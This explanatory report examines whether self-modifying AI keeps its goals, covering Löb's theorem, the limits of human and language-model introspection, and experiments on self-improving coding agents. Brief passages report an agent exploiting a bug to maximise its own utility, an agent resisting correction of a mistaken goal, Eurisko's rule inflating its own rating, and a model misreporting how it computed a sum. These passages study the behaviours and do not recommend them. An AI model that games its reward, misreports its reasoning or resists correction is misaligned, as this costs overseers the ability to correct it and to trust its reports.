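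Everitt and colleagues describe a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface that lets it set its own utility to the maximum, whatever happens. A hedonistic agent would use the bug and then have no reason to win at chess. A realistic agent would leave the bug alone, because using it would make its future self play worse. An ignorant agent has no reason to change its goals, but it could damage itself by accident because it doesn't account for how a change would affect its later behaviour.

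An earlier proof, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), relied on the rule that an agent modifies itself only when it expects to gain. Everitt and colleagues showed that a realistic agent needs no such rule, because even if it breaks ties at random, every change it makes will be harmless as judged by its original goal.

The derivation therefore needs an agent that judges the future by a fixed U, knows how a modification would affect its behaviour, and chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. These are substantial assumptions about machines, not claims about human beings, and nobody needs to introspect to follow the proof. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points to common learning methods that violate them. For example, *model-free* learners learn which actions tend to bring reward without predicting what those actions will lead to, so they never compare two futures by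 their current utility function.

Omohundro's case for expected utility begins with circular preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, using up time and fuel without ending up anywhere she likes better. A theorem from economics shows more generally that an agent that can't lose resources in such ways must act as if it were maximising some utility function. Omohundro expects a self-improving machine to look for such weaknesses in itself and remove them.

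The theorem is sound, but it doesn't show that a particular machine is free of such weaknesses or will ever remove them all. Omohundro also calls self-improvement "in some sense a force of nature" and mentions that the human self-improvement industry takes in $8 billion a year. This spending is evidence from behaviour rather than introspection, but it shows only that people will pay to improve themselves.

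A fixed U also has a problem, because an agent that learns may revise the picture of the world in which its goal made sense. Suppose eighteenth-century chemists had built a machine to maximize its store of caloric, the fluid they thought heat was made of. Once the machine learned that heat is the motion of particles, its utility function would refer to something that doesn't exist. It might decide to collect fast-moving particles or hot objects, or conclude that every future was worth zero. Its old goal doesn't settle which of these counts as keeping the goal. Theorists call this an *ontological crisis*.

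The remaining assumption, that the system knows accurately what a modification will do, makes the argument depend on self-knowledge again. Omohundro doesn't use human introspection as evidence, but his machine needs to understand itself well. He recognizes this and argues that such systems will want to study themselves carefully before changing anything, since a small mistake could ruin their whole future by their own standards. But wanting to understand themselves doesn't ensure that they can. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows the consequences of each modification, and they call relaxing this assumption an important next step.

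Stable goals are not always desirable. If the designers gave the agent the wrong utility function, a realistic agent would resist their attempts to correct it.

### Trusting a successor

An agent that wants to keep its goals must also make sure that its next version will act on them. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty that arises if the agent tries to prove that it will.

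Imagine an agent that acts only when it can prove, in some system of logic T, that the action is safe. It is about to hand over to a successor that also reasons in T and follows the same rule. The successor will face situations that the agent can't foresee, so the agent can't check each future action in advance. It would like to argue in general terms:

1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved in T that the action is safe.
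2. If T proves that an action is safe, the action is safe.
3. Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.

The agent can't establish step 2. Since it reasons in T, it would need T to prove, for every claim P of this kind, that "if T proves P, then P is true". *Löb's theorem* (1955) rules this out. If T is powerful enough to do ordinary arithmetic and can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can already prove P. The agent can therefore trust a proof of P in T only when it could have proved P itself, which doesn't help with actions it hasn't considered.

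The danger of trusting T on everything is clearest when P is the statement 0 = 1. If T proved "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", then by Löb's theorem T would also prove 0 = 1. From that falsehood T could prove anything, including that every action is safe.

An agent can use a strong formal system to justify trusting a weaker one. But its successor must then reason in the weaker system and choose an even weaker one for its own successor, so each generation can prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered only partial solutions to this problem.

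*Tiling Agents*, a LessWrong entry named after agents that reproduce themselves like repeating floor tiles, calls this problem the *Löbian obstacle*, which applies to agents that require proof. Engineers replacing one program with another usually accept tests and a low risk of failure rather than proof, and a machine might do the same. One reader of *Seeking Collaborators*, a later post about research on tiling agents, asked how much the obstacle matters and preferred to study systems in which part of the learning algorithm never changes, since these might be easier to reason about and could still become very powerful.

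Probably no one could have found this difficulty by introspection, because people trust their own future reasoning without effort. Readers who imagine Gandhi turning down the pill don't wonder whether he can prove that he will reason soundly tomorrow.

### Arguments from human minds

Other arguments for stable goals start from people. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that persons differ from other creatures in having *second-order desires*, which are desires about their own desires. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette and also wish she didn't want it. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but his idea suggests a reason to expect stable goals in any mind that can reflect, because such a mind could care which desires it has and protect them from change.

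The idea relies on introspection less than one might expect. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a summary of the essay, notes that on Frankfurt's account a person can want something without feeling anything at the prospect, and even without knowing that she wants it. An observer can therefore look for second-order desires in what people do. A smoker who gives her cigarettes to a neighbour every evening probably wants to stop wanting them, whatever she says. Introspection matters more in Frankfurt's later work, where he asks whether a person identifies wholeheartedly with one of her desires. Someone who smokes on Mondays and throws the packet away on Tuesdays has shown both desires, but we would probably have to ask her which one she regards as her own.

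But second-order desires are a poor basis for arguing that goals will be stable. Gandhi doesn't need one to refuse the pill, since not wanting people to die is enough. The chess robot also refuses, though it has no desires about its desires. And the smoker's second-order desire is to get rid of a goal she has, so it makes her goals more likely to change.

In 2022 the AI researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope made a broader case for learning from people. Researchers had long wondered how to build a machine that cares about something in the real world, with diamonds as a standard example, but they couldn't be sure their favourite approaches would lead anywhere. Turner and Pope pointed out that some people do care about diamonds. Some process must have produced that concern, so there is certainly something to discover. They recommended asking, for each problem in giving a machine goals, how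 people manage it.

Much of the argument for stable goals rests on behaviour. People who love dogs keep feeding and walking them after learning that dogs consist of cells. Anyone can observe this, and it shows that people can keep caring about something through the kind of change that left the caloric machine without a goal.

People rely on introspection when they explain *why* they have a value. In a discussion of these ideas, one participant attributed a concern for animals partly to a tendency to be moved by suffering, and cited a psychological theory of moral foundations. Another replied that there was little evidence that the theory explains why people differ. The first participant's explanation could be right, but it was given long after the attitude formed, and Nisbett and Wilson showed how easily people repeat a popular theory when they explain what caused their attitudes.

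Critics also object that humans are an unpromising model because their brains are an untidy product of evolution and they often treat each other badly. A defender answered that no bird can lift a ton, yet the aerodynamics of bird flight also apply to aircraft that can. This reply is fair, but it depends on knowing the aerodynamics, and nobody yet has a comparable account of how human values form. Until someone does, we can't tell whether the process would work in a machine. Turner and Pope's argument therefore gives researchers a good reason to study people, but it doesn't yet support a conclusion about whether a machine's goals would last.

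### Opinions that changed without anyone noticing

A simpler argument from human experience is that our deepest values have stayed much the same while we learned and grew, so the values of other minds probably would too. This argument depends directly on people's reports of their own stability, which psychologists have tested.

Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell (1970) asked university students how much control students should have over the courses on offer. About a week later, the researchers had the students write essays against student control. Those who had apparently chosen freely to write the essay moved towards the view they had defended. When asked to recall their original answers, they gave answers that matched their new opinions and seemed unaware that they had changed their minds. The high-school students who changed sides on busing, described earlier, made the same mistake.

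The study began as part of a dispute over why writing the essay changes the writer's opinion. Some psychologists thought that people feel uncomfortable when they act against their views, and change the views to relieve the discomfort. Bem thought that people work out their attitudes from what they have just done. On either theory, a sincere report that one's opinion hasn't changed is weak evidence that it hasn't. But few people care as deeply about university courses as Gandhi did about killing, so the finding may not apply to goals like his.

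In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a trick like the one with the swapped photographs, but with moral questions. According to Corbyn's *People Can Be Tricked into Reversing Their Opinions on Morality*, they asked 160 volunteers to rate 12 statements in a two-page survey. Some volunteers rated general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can be permissible, and others rated issues in the news. When a volunteer turned the page, hidden glue lifted off part of the first sheet and revealed reworded statements underneath. The volunteer's rating stayed in place but now expressed the opposite opinion. For example, someone who had agreed that the government should *not* monitor email on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that it should.

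The experimenters then asked volunteers to explain several of their answers, including two that had been reversed. Sixty-nine percent of the volunteers missed at least one of the two reversals, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original position at least once.

These people may not have changed their values. Someone might think that surveillance catches criminals and also that it invades privacy, answer the survey based on whichever came to mind first, and then sincerely defend the other side. But the experiment shows that many people can't tell, a few minutes later, which side of a moral question they took.

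The explanations may also change what people believe. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues reversed some of the answers that 140 people had given on political issues. Participants corrected only about half of the reversals. When they rated the same issues again a week later, their opinions had moved towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those asked to give arguments for their supposed views. A second experiment, with 232 people, had the same result. Confabulation can thus help create the attitude it is supposed to explain. In a loose sense, these participants modified themselves without considering whether they wanted to.

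### Predicting one's own future values

Gandhi's choice also depends on predicting what he would want after taking the pill. People predict their own values whenever they sign a long mortgage or get a tattoo.

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, studied the personalities, values and preferences of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. At every age, people remembered more change than people ten years younger predicted. For example, 38-year-olds remembered more change than 28-year-olds expected. In another of their studies, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform today.

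The study has drawn two main criticisms. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that it relied on people's memories of their former selves instead of data on actual change, so the forecasts may have been right and people may exaggerate how much they have changed. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly addressed this by comparing their results with a survey that measured the personalities of several thousand Americans twice, about a decade apart. The changes in that survey were close to what the study's participants remembered and larger than what participants predicted. But the survey followed different people, and the comparison covered only personality.

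The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg's objection, which Berreby reported on the website Big Think, concerns the questions about preferences. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 30% chance that each of five favourites (her favourite food, music, hobby, friend and holiday) will be different in ten years. Her best guess about each is that it will stay the same, so she answers "no change" five times. But if the five are independent, the chance that at least one will change is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. She can consistently expect some favourite to change without being able to say which. According to Berreby, only the personality study compared like with like. The objection doesn't apply to that study's result, but it makes the figures on favourite things weaker evidence of an illusion than they appear to be.

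Bem and McConnell's students underestimated how much they had changed, while Quoidbach's participants may have exaggerated it. The conditions differed greatly, since the students were recalling one opinion from a week earlier and Quoidbach's participants were summing up ten years of their lives. Still, researchers can't correct for such errors simply by assuming that people change more than they report.

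### Changes that arrive without a label

None of these studies casts much doubt on Gandhi's refusal. He knows what the pill does, whereas nobody told the students that writing an essay would change their opinion. Many of them would probably have refused a pill that had the same effect. People can firmly resist changes they recognise and still undergo others without noticing. They are like the ignorant agent, which doesn't want a new goal but can acquire one because it doesn't foresee how its actions will change it.

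Omohundro's derivation does not depend on how well people know their own values, because it describes agents that meet its assumptions, which people do not. For the same reason, a person's certainty that she would refuse the pill adds nothing to the proof. The argument from our own apparent stability is much weaker because people's memories and forecasts are poor evidence for its premise, though the premise may be true. Psychologists could get better evidence by measuring the same people's values repeatedly over many years instead of asking them to remember.

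Such a study still wouldn't settle whether a self-modifying machine would keep its goals. Most changes available to the machine would look like a faster search method or a better model of the world, with no label stating their effect on its goals. If the machine couldn't tell which of these changes would also alter its goals, it might refuse every explicit offer to change its goals and still lose them.

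## Can language models report their own workings?

A machine that rewrites itself can avoid accidentally changing its goals only if it can tell how each change would affect them. That requires some knowledge of its own workings, and one premise of the self-improvement argument is that a machine could see its workings better than people see theirs. Researchers can test this premise on language models because they can ask a model about its own thinking and also record and alter its internal states.

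### Numbers that anyone can read

A language model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. When the model processes text, the weights determine its *activations*, the temporary numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. Anyone with the model's file can print every weight and, with suitable software, every activation.

Suppose a printout shows that one neuron multiplies three of its inputs by 0.31, −1.20 and 0.07 and adds the results. A reader knows what the neuron calculates but not what the calculation is for. The inputs come from other neurons, which nobody has labelled either. Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*, adds that a component may stand for one concept in one context and something completely different in another.

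Ordinary code is easier to understand than a neural network because a programmer chose each step for a reason. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), language models develop their own strategies during training, and these "arrive inscrutable to us". Anthropic's researchers have built tools to trace the strategies, but the tools captured only a fraction of the computation, and the researchers needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words.

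A model that studied its own weights would face the same task as its developers, using evidence they also have. In normal use, it runs on its weights without reading them, much as a person runs on neurons without observing them, so only experiments can show whether it can report anything about what its weights do.

### How a model explained its addition

Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the answer, and the other worked out its last digit. If the estimate places the answer between 88 and 97, for example, and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95.

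When someone asked the model how it had reached 95, its answer described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic internally without such guidance.

The model's explanation resembles the human errors Nisbett and Wilson described, since an onlooker asked how someone had added the numbers would probably have given the same one. But a person who says she carried the 1 often did carry it, and could have said so at the time. The common theory of how people add comes from people, so it has a fair chance of being true of her, whereas the model applied it to a different kind of system.

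The same problem affects all of a model's reports about its mind. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that training text includes many examples of people introspecting, so a model can imitate them whether or not it introspects. If a theorist believes that discoveries come from sudden insight and ten models give the same account, this is little better evidence than the agreement of ten scientists who have all picked up the same folk theory.

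The steps a model writes out before answering are sometimes more reliable. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's tools showed it using the intermediate step it wrote down. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the tools found no trace of it. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there. A reader who saw only the text could easily have believed all three explanations.

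### Predicting its own answers

A model might still know things about itself that an outsider couldn't learn. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this by training a model to predict features of its own answers, such as whether a number would be even or what the second character would be. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If the first model relied only on its training examples, the second should have predicted the first's answers about as well.

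| Model whose answers were the target | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o predicted Llama's answers less accurately than Llama did, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model. Examples beyond the first 10,000 barely improved its predictions. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, without telling it how its own answers would change. On prompts where its answers changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35% of the time and the old ones 22%. This is encouraging for self-improvement, because a machine that modifies itself needs self-knowledge that stays accurate as it changes.

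However, the models were predicting what they would answer, not how they would arrive at it. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model asked for the second character of its answer works out the answer internally and then picks out the character. If the prompt is "Near the summits of Mount", it might arrive at "Fuji" and report "u", without any information about why it arrived at "Fuji". That would explain why the models could not predict features of longer answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Anyone with access to the model could also learn its answer more reliably by giving it the prompt.

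The advantage disappeared on a question with more practical value, which was whether Llama would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama learned to predict this with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted it with 76.5% accuracy.

Another difficulty is that GPT-4o and Llama are very different models. A person's twin may predict her better than a stranger does, without any access to her thoughts. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) therefore compared models with nearly identical ones. Some of their 21 models differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

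Song and colleagues chose grammar because they could measure a model's preferences directly. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so if it gives "The cats sleep" twenty times the probability of "The cats sleeps", it prefers the first, whatever it answers when prompted. They also asked each model which of two sentences was better English, then checked how well its answers matched its own probabilities and those of every other model.

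The models usually identified the better sentence. But a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than the similarity between models would predict, and the correlation between the two never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, also found that a model's replies had no special advantage in matching its own probabilities. The knowledge a model uses to answer questions about grammar therefore seems at least partly separate from the knowledge it uses to write.

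Song and colleagues' result doesn't refute Binder's, because they gave their models no training in self-prediction and tested none of the leading closed models. Training might create an ability that models otherwise lack. Li reports early results in which models trained to explain their own computations did better than other models trained to explain those same computations, especially when examples were scarce.

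### Planting a thought

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested more directly whether a model's reports depend on its internal state. He obtained the pattern of activations for a word such as "bread" by recording the model's activations in response to a question about that word and subtracting the average for other words. He then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought.

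He tried 50 words and counted a trial as a success only if the reply was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and identified the word correctly. The order matters because a model that has already written "bread" could infer the injection by reading its own text. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded about 20% of the time when the injection was at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one.

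A positive report from this model is therefore good evidence of an injection. With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate is probably below about 3%, so a positive report is at least six or seven times as likely with an injection as without one. The lack of a positive report is much weaker evidence that there was no injection. After an injection of "ocean", the model replied that it didn't detect anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Like the shoppers with the stockings, it denied something that had shaped its response.

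The 20% also depends on favourable conditions. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, it appeared to detect the injection in just 2 of 50 replies. Models trained only to predict text, without the later training that turns them into assistants, showed no net ability to detect injections. Lindsey also warns that the models may have made up other details, such as how an injected thought felt.

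Another of his experiments resembles the one with the swapped photographs. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. But if he also added the pattern for bread to the model's activations before that word, it tended to accept the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the text. Johansson and colleagues couldn't do the equivalent with their participants, which would have meant planting a preference for the swapped photograph in a person's brain.

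### Odd inputs and easy traces

Lindsey's main test compared altered trials with normal ones, so a model could succeed by detecting that something was odd, without detecting that anyone had tampered with its activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) separated these possibilities by adding trials that left the activations alone but used an odd prompt, which told the model that it was obsessed with some concept.

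Lindsey's basic result had been reproduced in two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B. But both models also often reported an injected thought when only the prompt was strange. When Singh and colleagues gave them a choice of three answers, "altered prompt", "altered activations" and "neither", Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly chose "neither". The Claude models might do better, but Singh and colleagues couldn't test them because outsiders have no access to their activations.

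Detecting that something is odd can still be useful. Someone who says "I feel strange" after taking a drug has made an accurate report, even if she is wrong about the cause. But she couldn't use that report to fix the problem. To repair itself, a machine would need to know what had gone wrong and where.

Singh and colleagues found a simpler problem in other studies, where models learned to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words did as well as the models or better. In one task, about whether an action was ethical, the researchers made the labels independent of what the sentences meant. The model's accuracy then fell almost to the level it would reach by always giving the most common label.

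Models can also base their self-reports on text they have just written. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. A model that had just written a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature, and one that had written a factual sentence reported a low one, regardless of the actual setting. Another model that read the same text could guess the temperature just as well.

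Even when a report does depend on an alteration, the alteration may be easy to detect. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave a model nine sentences, altered its activations during one of them and asked which it was. The model chose correctly 89.6% of the time when they made the change at the first layer, but only 37.7% when they made it six layers later. Guessing would give 11.1%. A simple classifier that read the model's activations was right 99.1% of the time for the first-layer change. The classifier also scored 37.2% on an untrained network, so the alteration leaves a trace that doesn't depend on what the model has learned. A model could report such a trace without having a general ability to inspect its own thinking.

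A model can also fail to report something that is affecting it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a pattern representing pain into a model. The pattern changed the model's behaviour and was still detectable at the point where the model formed its answer. The model could learn to name the pattern without error, but without that training it reported pain no more often than in matched control trials, apart from one difference of 2.2 percentage points.

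Some evidence points to specialised machinery. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies one internal component that affects whether a model reports an alteration and another that affects where the model says it occurred. Singh and colleagues had asked for evidence of this kind because accuracy alone can't show whether a system represents its own states. A simple program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a total passed some threshold would often be right without any such representation.

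### Teaching a model to report a neuron

Training can produce accurate reports that have nothing to do with the state they describe. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained models to report individual values, such as how active a particular neuron was at a particular word. With ordinary training, the models became very accurate. Tang and colleagues then replaced the neuron's value with another one and asked again. Here is an invented example of what usually happened:

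| | Real value | Report after ordinary training | Report after training with altered values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron left alone | 2.1 | About 2.1 | About 2.1 |
| Researchers set it to 7 | 7 | About 2.1 | About 7 |

After ordinary training, the model had learned to guess the value from other information, such as the surrounding words. Tang and colleagues call this *causal bypass*. The students who rated the job applicant for intelligence may have done something similar by using a common theory to infer what had influenced their ratings. Nobody could change those influences directly to see whether the students' reports changed too.

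Adding altered values to the training remedied this, because guessing from the words no longer worked. The models' reports then followed the real value much more closely and were more accurate on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali. But the models could not do the same for neurons or layers left out of the training. More data could cover more of them, but a large model has a great many neurons, and one neuron's value reveals little about how the model solves a problem.

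A self-improving machine would also need to control its internal states, not just detect them. Aoki and colleagues gave four open models a score after each reply and told them to raise it, while requiring them to repeat the same sentence every time. The researchers did not tell the models that the score measured a property of their activations, such as how positive the sentence seemed. Over 50 rounds, the models showed no reliable control. In the sentiment test, the measured positivity rose even when the scores were random.

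### Experiments that are rarely possible on people

These studies have an advantage over most research on human introspection, because the experimenter can set the internal state, measure it, and run the same text again with only that state changed. Morris and colleagues had to estimate how each renter weighed size against kitchen quality from a hundred choices, and their estimates could be wrong. Tang and colleagues could read the neuron's value directly and check whether the state described in an accurate report had caused that report, which psychologists can rarely do.

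Researchers can check reports only about states they already know how to identify. They can plant the concept "bread" in a model because they have a pattern for it. But they have no comparable pattern for "tried a proof by contradiction because the direct route looked too long", so they couldn't easily check a model's claim to have done that. Planted states are also unusual. Tang and colleagues found that models used partly different components to report natural and altered values, so success with one doesn't guarantee success with the other.

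### How far the premise holds

The premise is clearly true of copying and recording, since a current language model with access to its own files could do both as well as its developers can. The evidence that models can access their workings from the inside is much weaker. Models can sometimes identify a planted concept, predict a short answer or, after special training, report on a particular neuron. People can't report on their individual neurons, so models have a real but narrow advantage there. None of these experiments gave people and models the same test, so they can't show which has better access overall. Most of the models tested are now old, and later ones may do better.

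To support an argument about self-improvement, a model's reports would have to depend on the natural states they describe and be more accurate than those of an outsider with the same information. They would also have to cover the model's methods, not just its answers or single neurons, and stay accurate as the model changed. Li points out that keeping them accurate is hard because training a model to explain itself can change its behaviour and make the explanations it is learning outdated.

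Addition would be a good first test. A model with the access the premise describes could report that it had combined a rough estimate with an exact last digit. If researchers then disabled the part that finds the last digit, the model should report having only the estimate, even if nobody had told it about the change.

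## What other evidence can show how systems improve themselves

Researchers can find out whether a machine has improved without its account of its own thinking. They can let a program change its own code and test the result, measure how fast a company's models are getting better, or estimate how much extra research each advance makes possible.

### Programs that rewrite their own code

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a *Gödel machine*, a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, and Löb's theorem further limits what an agent can prove about its successors. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests changes instead of requiring a proof.

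They began with a single coding agent, made of a language model and a short program that let the model run commands and edit files. The model itself never changed. The agent could rewrite everything around it, including its instructions and tools. The system then repeated four steps:

1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that have scored well and have few descendants.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
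3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming problems. If it can still edit code it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a standard set of programming problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a second set, Polyglot. The agents had made fairly mundane changes, such as viewing a few lines of a file instead of all of it, or making several attempts at a problem and having a model choose the best.

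Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions of their system. In one, the original agent wrote every change, so better agents could not help find further improvements. Scores rose early and then levelled off. The other version had no archive and always built on the latest agent, so one bad change held back everything after it. In the full SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents, so a system that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

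These results support a modest version of the premise that better access leads to better redesign. The agents read their own code and logs and used them to make useful changes. But their access was not privileged, and the changes had to be tested to find out which ones had helped, just as ideas from introspection do.

The changes also helped with a different model. When Zhang and colleagues ran the first and best agents on the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first scored 19% and the best scored 59.5%.

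The method assumes that an agent that solves more programming problems is also better at improving itself. This is plausible because rewriting an agent is a programming task, but solving a problem that someone else has described is different from working out which feature an agent lacks. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, whose search considers a whole family of agents instead of one agent's score. This is closer to what matters for recursive self-improvement, because an agent with a mediocre score might still produce excellent successors.

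### Changing the way a program looks for changes

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the procedure that turned test logs into proposals, which its designers had written by hand for coding. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Hyperagents*. A *hyperagent* has one part that does the task and another, the improver, that can rewrite the whole program, including the improver itself.

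They tried it on two tasks besides coding: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing the scoring rule used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives the median result of five runs on problems held back for the final test.

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.00 |
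| The same, adapted by hand to each task | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |

The starting agent scored 0 because it did not give its answers in the required format, so part of the rise to 0.71 came from learning that format. An existing program for reviewing papers scored 0.63, which is a fairer baseline. The full system's lead over the version that people had customised for each task could also be chance, but it did about as well as that version.

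The researchers then tested whether the improver had learned anything general. They moved it to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and let it rewrite agents for 50 rounds without changing itself. It raised the score from 0 to 0.62, whereas the original improver typically made no progress. Moving only the part that did the old tasks raised the score by 0.10. The improver had evidently learned something about improving programs that applied beyond papers and robots, though some of it may have been as simple as checking the answer format first.

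In this report's terms, that is the best experimental evidence so far of a system getting better at improving itself, but it does not show that the gains compound.

When Zhang and colleagues let the improver keep changing itself for 200 rounds, the version with earlier experience reached 0.64 and a version that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could be chance. Earlier experience helped at first, but the version without it had roughly caught up by the end. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

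In the main experiments, neither system could change its tests or scoring, so people still defined what counted as better. That restriction is sensible, because Eurisko's rule H59 raised its own rating by crediting itself with other rules' discoveries.

### Whether an agent can judge its own learning

Some researchers think agents should take over more of that judgement. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, begin with human *metacognition*, or thinking about one's own thinking. They describe an athlete learning a new sport, who assesses her strengths, plans her training, watches her progress and changes the plan. They argue that agents also need to know what they can do, plan what and how to learn, and evaluate how the learning went.

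In most current systems, people choose the tasks, the training method and the measure of success in advance. Liu and van der Schaar expect these fixed arrangements to fail when an agent moves to a new kind of task, or when it outgrows a method that suited it earlier. The hyperagent results give some support to the first prediction, because the original Darwin Gödel Machine made no progress outside coding until people adapted it.

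The analogy with people is less encouraging than they suggest. The students who studied paintings and physics also evaluated their own learning, and many preferred the worse method. The athlete does better because she uses outside feedback, tracking how many of her passes succeed and going to a coach when practising alone stops working.

The same is true of two systems that Liu and van der Schaar discuss. STaR trains a model on its own written reasoning, but only where the reasoning led to the correct answer, so it needs an answer key. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, chooses its own next task and did better than agents following a curriculum designed by an expert. That is good evidence for letting an agent plan its learning. But Voyager measures its progress partly by the items it has made, and the game determines whether it has made them, regardless of Voyager's own judgment.

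To see why outside feedback matters so much, suppose a model answers 100 questions and then reviews its answers. It corrects a quarter of the wrong ones but changes a tenth of the right ones to wrong ones.

| | Right at first | After reviewing everything | After reviewing only the answers a checker marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 40 | 51 | 55 |
| Stronger model | 80 | 77 | 85 |

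The same self-criticism helps the weaker model and harms the stronger one, because the stronger model has fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers it could make wrong. With a reliable checker, both improve. Real models will correct wrong answers and spoil right ones at different rates, which may change as the models improve. Liu and van der Schaar cite a similar 2024 finding by Yuda Song and colleagues that fixed self-improvement loops became less effective as models' ability to solve problems outpaced their ability to judge the solutions.

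One hyperagent run shows how reflection and outside scores can work together. The system began keeping notes on its earlier versions. It recorded that version 55 predicted paper decisions with 63% accuracy but was too harsh, accepting only a quarter of the papers. Version 64 was more balanced but slightly less accurate, so the system proposed combining the two. A later version accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%. In its next note, the system described this as an over-correction and set out stricter criteria.

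The diagnosis of harshness was reasonable, but the fix made things worse, which the system detected from the scores. This is only one episode, and the researchers did not test a version that reflected without access to scores, so we can't tell from it how much the scores contributed.

### How fast one company is improving its models

Self-modifying agents edit small programs around a fixed model, while AI companies improve the models themselves, using large staffs, a lot of computing power and, increasingly, AI. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR tried to measure whether that work has sped up.

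According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. METR interviewed about fifteen staff and studied internal data on benchmark results, computing power, headcount and AI use. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

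The main measurement uses an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025:

| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

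The choice of method therefore matters about as much as the statistical uncertainty. The comparison also treats each point on the index as equal progress, anywhere on the scale. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes the top of the scale harder to measure.

METR had more difficulty working out the cause. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase in speed. If the pace doubled and the effects of the causes add up, Anthropic would have been working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution.

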